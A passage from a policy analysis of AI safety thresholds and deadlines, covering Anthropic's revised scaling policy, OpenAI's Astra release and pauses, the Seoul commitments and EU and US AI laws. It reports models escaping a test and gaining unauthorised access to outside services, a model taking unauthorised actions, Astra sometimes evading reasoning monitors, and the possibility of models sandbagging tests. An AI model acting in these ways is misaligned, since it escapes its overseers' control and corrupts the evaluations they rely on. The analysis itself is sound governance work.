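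Anthropic said it had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would be a public event that persuaded other companies and governments to act. Instead, it was unsure whether its models had reached a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to take expensive precautions. It was also disappointed that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

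The last problem was that a single company could not supply the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was currently impossible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it said this would have defeated their purpose.

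### What replaced the promise to pause

The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Amodei and Anthropic's board approved it unanimously, according to a TIME report summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It presents most of the stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and no longer makes a general promise to pause if those safeguards are not ready. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and those who stopped will no longer be able to do useful safety research.

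Anthropic has replaced the promise with a public "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as binding. It also reports every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including unreleased ones that add significantly to it.

The policy still calls for delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, so it can wait. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic must match them. Companies keep this kind of information secret, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know whether either situation applies.

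In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors did not have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. When Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing, its default is therefore now to carry on rather than to be cautious.

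The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models might soon have reached. The old policy required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could fully do the job of a junior remote researcher at the company. The new policy set only the higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic made this change in the same month it admitted that the lower threshold was becoming harder to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6.

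### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety work fell behind. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a sceptic at the time that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI risk, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, so that it could not change course later.

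The policy also had an escape clause from the start. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in October 2024, so that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

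Karnofsky cites such clauses as evidence that the aim was never for one company to pause alone, although he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression. In his view, companies' policies were supposed to speed up safety work, show lawmakers what was practical, and build agreement about the risks. He defends the new policy mainly on the ground that the old one had begun to do harm:

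- Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky thinks the company could have achieved only by pausing, possibly for years.
- Staff therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think that they made any unreasonable decisions, but he did not want to rely on their resisting that pressure.
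- A pause would probably have looked like crying wolf, because Anthropic could not have proved that its models were dangerous. It would also have helped competitors to raise money and recruit.
- Goals work best when people can reach them. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he would go faster trying for a personal best than for a world record.

Critics accept much of this but still call it a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long review that quotes many of them, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its word. But he argues that people relied on the promise and that breaking it will make later agreements between companies and governments harder. He adds that the old escape clause applied only if a rival crossed a threshold first, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to do so. Habryka thinks Anthropic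 was right to drop the old policy because it was unworkable, but should still answer for having made it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argues that Anthropic and its staff had already used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputes some of that but concedes that the company and many of its staff made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, which he attributes to poor judgement.

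In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger replied that he had said only that the lines were clear, and that Anthropic might still redraw them. Habryka answered that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Hubinger also said that people should now put less faith in such policies, because the policies were meant to lead to regulation, which had become extremely unlikely.

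Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They reason that if Anthropic could not meet its own standard, it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because a company that relied on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its own model added little to the danger. However, they fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and think Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation.

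The critics are right that a reader of the 2023 policy could reasonably have expected a pause, and Anthropic did little to correct that impression. It is harder to say whether the company was wrong to withdraw the promise. A commitment protects nobody if the company that made it would certainly abandon it, and this one had become a case of time inconsistency, in which a promise that seemed best when it was made no longer seems best when it is time to keep it. But a reputation for keeping promises when doing so is hard is one of the few things that could make a company's next commitment believable, and Anthropic's reputation for this is now weaker.

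### OpenAI's Astra model

OpenAI reached its hardest decision in the summer of 2026, soon after an accident. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July several of the company's models got out of an internal test and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to four other services. Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI was preparing for release, was not involved.

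| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Restricted some research immediately after the Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused some work on it |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week halt in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
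| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Critical is the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds for hacking. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the weights. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and said government agencies and outside safety groups would test the model.

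This was a partial pause. A strict reader of OpenAI's framework might have expected all work on Astra to stop until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Instead, OpenAI wrote the missing requirements as it went along and let each piece of work resume once that work met them. Many pieces were still waiting to resume on 18 August. The company could defend this approach by pointing out that it had only preliminary evidence and needed to run the model to test it.

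The evidence soon became stronger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI wrote a new test using 20 flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. Astra's later success on Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, is consistent with the designation.

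OpenAI announced in a single statement that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough. Outsiders therefore had two days to examine both judgements before the release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests written to get round its training, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a determined user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59 percent of the time. OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers and limits on who can use the most advanced hacking abilities, but its framework contained no number that outsiders could use to judge whether 91.5 percent was enough.

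One safeguard had become less dependable. OpenAI's monitors check the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could control that reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In other tests, Astra followed safety restrictions more consistently than the earlier model, and OpenAI judged the overall risk acceptable.

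### Was it the threshold or the accident?

OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of why it slowed down. On 18 August it cited both the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra. According to Forlini, the company told journalists the same day that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September it said it had halted some training for two weeks after the incident to make its systems more secure.

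The dates support the September version. The halt affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. If the two-week halt was over by 18 August, as OpenAI's wording implies, it began no later than 4 August. OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until the night of 6 August. Earlier that week, one of its engineers had told a security conference that the company was already slowing research to improve security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

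Anthropic also had incidents to report in late July, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions during a test by the AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking by then, so an accident was evidently enough to make a leading developer stop some training for at least as long as OpenAI did.

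The threshold better explains other parts of OpenAI's response. The company applied its strictest security rules to all work involving Astra, even though Astra had done nothing wrong, and added a further monitoring requirement for the model on the day it announced its finding. It also held back the release. OpenAI kept a large training run for future versions of Astra on hold while it set higher standards for safety and security, and restarted the run on 28 August. Both causes probably contributed to that delay.

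So the threshold caused the safeguards and the later release, and the accident caused most of the halt in training. But the accident may also have made OpenAI take its threshold more seriously. A company that had just lost control of several models would have found it hard to argue about the meaning of "Critical", especially with journalists and its own staff watching. Several senior safety staff had already left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

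In February Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's, and that trying to raise the alarm would make Anthropic look deluded. In August OpenAI slowed down, partly because of such a policy, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the move as a possible guide for the future. Karnofsky could fairly answer that a few weeks is not a significant delay. The public had also just seen AI models break into real companies, which was much easier to understand than an ambiguous biology test.

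### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November 2026. Amodei said the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

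Amodei said that neither an incident nor a threshold had prompted the decision. The new policy did not require the delay, so Anthropic did, voluntarily and on its own, something close to what it had refused to promise in February. The delay supports Karnofsky's claim that a company may still slow down without a binding commitment. But it also shows the claim's limit, because nobody could have known in advance that Anthropic would slow down, or for how long.

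The AI Futures Project modelled the effect of the training delay in December, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*. Its median estimate was that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. A likely reason is that other developers and Anthropic's smaller projects continue, so the company can recover some of the lost time.

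This figure is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a single company can slow the whole field. But Anthropic also wanted time to prepare, and it can use all six weeks for that. If its engineers can secure the systems that will hold the next model in that time, the company gains more than a month of lead time while slowing its progress only a little. This helps only with Anthropic's own models, however, because a dangerous model from a less careful rival would arrive at nearly the same time as before.

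### Do companies reinterpret thresholds once models reach them?

Sceptics have long expected companies to change their thresholds whenever a model gets close to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, says that every AI company he can recall has gone back on a promise of expensive safety measures once it had to pay for them. Several of the changes at Anthropic fit this prediction. It narrowed ASL-3 security about a week before applying it, dropped the promise to define ASL-4 two months before it would have fallen due, and gave up the pause when its leaders expected to cross the next thresholds within two years. In October 2024 it had also downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive independently, so that reaching it would lead to more tests and faster preparation but no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

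OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety framework just as a model reached the framework's top level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023, when the dangers it described were still hypothetical.

But both companies also chose caution when a result was uncertain. Anthropic could have insisted in May 2025 that nobody had proved Claude Opus 4 dangerous, and OpenAI could have waited until September to act on Astra. Some revisions have also made their rules stricter. OpenAI now requires more evidence during training that a model behaves as intended, and Anthropic's risk reports cover some models that the public cannot use.

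Other changes are hard to classify. In February 2026, Anthropic's higher biological threshold applied to a model that could significantly help expert teams cause a disaster far worse than COVID-19. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* applies to a disaster comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must now be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which probably makes it harder to reach. An outsider cannot easily tell which change matters more without knowing how close Anthropic's models were to the threshold at the time.

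The burden of compliance explains these cases better than the idea that companies always weaken their commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI kept to their thresholds when they could build the required safeguards in weeks or months. Anthropic abandoned its commitment when compliance might have meant stopping for years while competitors continued. Governments have behaved similarly with automatic budget rules, tolerating moderate penalties and cancelling severe ones. However, there are only two AI cases, and the companies chose to disclose both. If another developer had wrongly decided that its model had not crossed a threshold, the public would probably not know.

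Chris Painter of METR has a different concern about Anthropic's new approach. Because it sets no definite point at which a model triggers a pause, he worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the risk rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm. Even if a company can later rewrite a threshold, it may at least have to explain the change publicly.

### What the companies delayed, and for how long

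| Case | What set it off | What the company delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A possible threshold for weapons | Nothing that it disclosed | None |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Mainly the Hugging Face incident | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August to September 2026 | The Critical threshold | Astra's release, and work on it that fell short of new security rules | 27 days from the announcement to the release; longer for some work |
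| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Two incidents | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Its leaders' judgement | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The threshold delayed Astra's release by at most 27 days. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so some of that time would have passed anyway. Claude Opus 4 seems not to have been delayed, because Anthropic had prepared its safeguards in advance. If-then commitments are supposed to work this way, so a short delay does not by itself mean that a threshold failed, and a long delay may only show that the company started preparing late.

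In each case the developer decided whether to stop, what to fix and when to resume. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but criticised them as "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He wanted delays that other companies could predict and check. A developer has less to lose by stopping if it expects its rivals to stop at the same point, but none of these five decisions gave rivals that assurance.

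## Have dated promises and legal deadlines on AI been kept?

A calendar date avoids the arguments over test results that make capability thresholds hard to apply, because anyone can check whether a company published a document or a law took effect on time. By December 2026, AI companies and governments had kept some of their dates and moved or missed others. Just over half of the companies that promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks did so on time. Laws on the most capable models took effect on schedule in Europe and California, but the EU and Colorado postponed more demanding rules for AI used in areas such as hiring and lending.

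### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks and which risks they would consider intolerable. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the level they considered intolerable, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The promises were voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline risked little more than embarrassment.

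Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and the South Korean company Naver published one later in 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, within about a week of the summit. Elon Musk's company xAI released only a draft.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the other six. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu AI had published no framework. In Seoul, Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman had said he looked forward to "discussing our safety framework" at the summit in France. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices.

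Fewer companies count as having kept the commitment if their frameworks must also contain everything they promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 companies had not fully met the commitment, including Meta, which had published on time. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus, and six companies got an F.

The deadline probably did speed up some companies. Five finished within the same few days, much as bargainers in laboratory experiments settle just before time runs out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies announced more than half of the 12 frameworks then in existence in 2025. But the pressure seems to have ended with the summit, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same 12 companies in December 2025. Four more companies had joined the commitments after Seoul, and two of them,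 Magic and Nvidia, published frameworks. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) likewise found that eight of the 20 signatories had not kept the promise.

xAI had set itself a second date, 10 May 2025, for turning its draft into a final framework. It missed that one too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The framework that xAI (2025) eventually published carries the date 20 August, 102 days late. But when California was about to make frameworks compulsory on 1 January 2026, xAI (2025) issued a new version on 30 December that it said complied with the state's law. The company thus missed its own date by more than three months and met the legal one with two days to spare. The second task was easier, because xAI already had a framework to revise, but the threat of a fine probably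 helped.

### OpenAI's four-year target

OpenAI set itself a much harder deadline in July 2023. It formed a "Superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to get AI systems to do what people intend, even when the systems are far more intelligent than people. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. The company promised them 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, and acknowledged that they might not succeed.

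Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised 20 percent.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI has not yet missed the date. But the problem is still unsolved, as was clear in July 2026, when several OpenAI models escaped from a test.

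A missed research target is weak evidence that a company didn't try, because no deadline can guarantee a scientific discovery. But OpenAI did control how many people and computers it assigned to the work, and the team lasted only ten months. The company had promised the computing power over four years without saying how much the team would get each year, so outsiders had no date on which they could say that OpenAI had fallen behind.

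### The EU's staged dates

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024, with different starting dates for different parts. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, applied from 2 February 2025. Rules for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, although the European Commission could not fine the models' makers until a year later. Most of the remaining rules applied from 2 August 2026. All three stages began on time, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026.

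The rules for general-purpose models are the ones that deal with catastrophic risks. Companies can comply by following a code of practice that covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Zhang and colleagues explain that, under the code, each company should define at least one level of risk that its models have not yet reached, and estimate when they might go beyond its highest level. This estimate gives regulators a forecast to plan around, which the companies' voluntary frameworks generally do not provide.

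The EU postponed a different set of rules, for "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, keep records and let people oversee them. The rules for sensitive uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the rules for products a year later.

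Companies were supposed to be able to comply by following technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that date, so in June 2025 the Commission gave them until August, and they missed that too. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Many national governments were also late to set up the authorities that would supervise compliance with the rules.

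In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the fixed dates with a trigger. The rules would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready for sensitive uses, and 12 months after for products, with a latest start date for each. Parliament and the member states rejected the trigger and made the latest start dates the new deadlines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets them at 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for products, a delay of 12 months.

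Lawmakers almost failed to postpone the high-risk rules in time. The member states gave final approval on 29 June 2026, and the law came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of those rules would have applied. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a law firm's briefing, describes the publication as coming "at the very last minute". Until then, a cautious company had to prepare for rules it expected to be postponed.

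The delay will also have some permanent effects. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is generally exempt from them unless its maker significantly changes the design, and the maker can keep selling new copies. A company that launches a hiring tool in spring 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without following rules that would have applied under the original date.

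But lawmakers used the same law to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after they signed the law. They could move quickly when the harm was already visible and the remedy did not depend on unfinished standards.

### Was the EU right to wait?

The best argument for postponement is that companies could not have complied sensibly in August 2026. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what the law's general wording required, and national regulators might have judged the same product differently. Some systems also need approval from an outside body, and governments had been slow to set up the process for appointing those bodies. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay to a wish to have standards and guidelines available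 before the duties apply. Enforcing the original date could have raised costs without making anyone much safer, and keeping the date but ignoring it would have taught companies that the EU doesn't enforce its laws.

Critics can reply that people have less reason to prepare for a deadline if it moves whenever they are not ready. A company that spent heavily to meet the 2026 date gained no advantage over a competitor that did nothing, and that competitor may now expect another postponement in 2027.

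Companies have most reason to put off preparing for a deadline when the date can move and the standards are unfinished, and both were true of the EU's high-risk rules. Suppose, for illustration, that preparing in time costs a company 100 and being unprepared when the rules start costs 300. If the date moves, a company that prepared early must spend another 50 to adapt to the final standards, while one that waited spends 100 in total. Waiting is then cheaper on average if the chance of postponement is above 80 percent. If the standards were already final, early preparation would not have to be redone, and waiting would never be cheaper.

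The EU had handled late guidance on general-purpose models differently. The Commission has not requested formal standards for these models and relied on the code of practice instead. The code was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the rules applied. The EU kept the August date, and companies had a year to adjust before they could be fined. The same approach would have been harder for high-risk systems, because many more companies make and use them and they can require outside approval.

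By the summer of 2026, postponement was probably the better choice, because nobody could have produced the missing standards in time. The EU made its mistake earlier, by imposing no consequences on the bodies that missed their 2025 deadlines. The hammer provisions in US hazardous waste law made companies want the rules finished on time, whereas late standards in Europe gave companies more time to comply. Industry experts also help write those standards, although that does not mean they stalled on purpose.

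The new law requires the Commission to have the remaining support ready in good time. The Commission must publish guidelines for makers of regulated products by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules for those products start, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules start. But the rules' new start dates do not depend on this work. If it is late again, lawmakers will have to choose, as they did in 2026, between postponing the rules and letting them apply without the support.

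In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the delay from the opposite position, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU gained time without fixing the rules, as the US Congress did each time it postponed a cut in doctors' fees.

### Colorado, California and New York

Colorado postponed its AI law, then replaced it before it took effect. In May 2024 it became the first US state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect on 1 February 2026. They could not agree on changes, so in August 2025 they moved the date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one that is due to take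 effect on 1 January 2027. Supporters of the original law could fairly say that the postponement gave its opponents time to weaken it, while critics could say that the state avoided imposing rules that even the governor thought needed work.

California's SB 53, by contrast, took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it, despite President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Zhang and colleagues note that overriding such laws would generally take an act of Congress. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

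SB 53 was easier to bring into force because it affects only a few large companies, most of which had already done some of the preparation by writing frameworks under the Seoul commitments. The EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's first law would have applied to many more businesses, including ones that use AI but don't develop it, and few of those had done similar work.

A framework published on time can still be weak. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as breaking it is legally unclear. A company can also reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe, but judged that they had "weak teeth" because some lacked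 numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet say how well companies will comply.

### A call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and on a way to enforce those limits. Possible examples included letting AI control nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human control.

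Governments had reached no such agreement by 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline. They had never accepted the deadline, and the signatories who set it had no power to make the agreement themselves, so no promise has been broken. Governments also face no consequences for ignoring it. The signatories argued that people would find it harder to keep control of AI in the coming years, and that argument will still apply after 2026. But if they set another deadline, governments will know that the first one passed without consequence.

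### The dates side by side

| Promise or rule | Original date | Consequence of missing it | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: 16 companies publish safety frameworks | 10 February 2025 | Bad publicity | Nine published on time, xAI released a draft, six did not comply |
| xAI finishes its framework | 10 May 2025 | Bad publicity | Published in August 2025 |
| OpenAI solves the alignment of superintelligent AI | July 2027 | None | Team dissolved in May 2024; problem unsolved |
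| EU bans on certain AI practices | 2 February 2025 | Fines, from August 2025 | Took effect on time |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Fines, from August 2026 | Took effect on time |
| European bodies write standards for high-risk AI | April 2025 | None | Missed, as was a second date; one standard published in October 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | Fines | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
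| EU rules for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | Fines | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Colorado's AI law | 1 February 2026 | Legal action by the state | Postponed to June 2026, then replaced by a law due in January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Took effect on time |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Not yet due |
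| Global Call for AI Red Lines: governments agree on limits | End of 2026 | None | No agreement |

The legal dates are easier to meet than the voluntary ones because a law takes effect unless legislators vote to stop it, whereas a company that has promised a document still has to write it. Taking effect on time is therefore a low standard, and it does not mean that companies obeyed the rules from the first day.

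Most of the legal rules that took effect on schedule either required a few well-prepared companies to describe and report what they were doing or banned a narrow set of practices. Those that were postponed would have made many businesses change their products or procedures, and in the EU the standards meant to help them do so did not exist. The size of the penalty does not explain the difference, because the EU postponed its high-risk rules even though it could impose large fines for breaking them.

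### Fast action without a date

The US government made one of its quickest interventions in AI without any deadline or published trigger. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. An executive order that month had called only for a voluntary system of early government access to new models, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But an October analysis in the law and national security publication Lawfare concluded that the US now had a licensing system in practice.

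The Commerce Department could act quickly because it already had the legal power and did not need a vote in Congress or an agreement among companies. Evidently, governments can sometimes act on AI without a preset date. But Anthropic could not prepare for an unpublished condition, and other developers could not tell from its case what would get their own models withdrawn.

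## What would make an AI trigger more likely to work?

Publishing a trigger would let developers prepare for it, but wouldn't make anyone comply. The pension formulas and default bans that held up best took effect without a new vote and had results that governments could accept. An AI trigger could be designed the same way, but someone would first have to find a good measure to base it on.

### A test that outsiders can repeat

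In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* noted that nobody had published a set of thresholds that everyone accepted. In July, Anterola and colleagues proposed a shared minimum standard for hacking, which companies could exceed. The test is a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. Once a model could complete all 32 by itself, its developer would have to strengthen its safeguards.

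Everyone would run the test with the same supporting software, the same preset number of attempts, and the same budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without a fixed budget, a company could stay under the threshold by giving its model fewer tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent.

Under the proposed shared minimum, both OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to act on their April 2026 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI rated it High, added safeguards and set up a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so it did not require any response.

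The proposal needs a small change. Anterola and colleagues require the bottom of the statistical range for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the matter. But with their method, a single success in ten attempts is enough, because the range then starts at about 0.25 percent. Requiring it to start above 5 percent would take three successes in ten. Mythos Preview would have triggered this stricter rule, but GPT-5.5 would not have.

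A developer might also train a model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on similar tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research records. A more ordinary problem is that tests become too easy. By December 2026 GPT-6 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a much harder network, so testers need new tests ready before models master the old ones.

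Biology has no comparable test. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission in April 2026 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A shared trigger is therefore practical now for hacking, but not yet for biological weapons, the danger that companies worried about first.

### Who should decide?

A developer that runs its own test loses money if the model reaches the threshold. One remedy is to let someone else decide whether it has, and another is to impose requirements on the developer when the result is unclear. Anthropic's old policy took the second approach by requiring ASL-3 safeguards in doubtful cases. A law could also set a date by which a developer must have a valid test result or have its model treated as having reached the threshold. Companies would then want the testing finished, as chemical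 companies once wanted the EPA to finish its rules.

Using outside judges also creates problems. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a system in which auditors halt development if they find a company's safety argument unconvincing. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling argument that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the auditors would rely on loose judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. Westover expects companies to continue much as before, but with official approval.

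A government could also use such judgements to punish a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing power is harder to abuse, because it applies equally to every company and an exception would be easy to spot.

These institutions mostly do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for describing how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure risk, define thresholds or choose assessors. Companies that propose rules also have a stake in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown could help the leader keep its place. That does not make the idea wrong, but it is a good reason for somebody else to set the terms.

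### A consequence that people will carry out

A trigger is more believable if its consequence is mild. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when keeping it might have meant stopping for years. The AI Futures Project instead proposes that companies devote about 70 percent of their computing power to serving customers, so they could keep earning money while their research slowed.

Mild consequences may be too weak for severe dangers, so a trigger may need several steps. Anterola and colleagues suggest three for hacking: a model that helps a person through a long attack, one that finds unknown flaws by itself, and one that breaks into well-defended systems from start to finish. In June 2026, Amodei suggested a similar stepped approach for the law as a whole, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Testing would become mandatory, and stricter rules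 might follow if AI became more dangerous.

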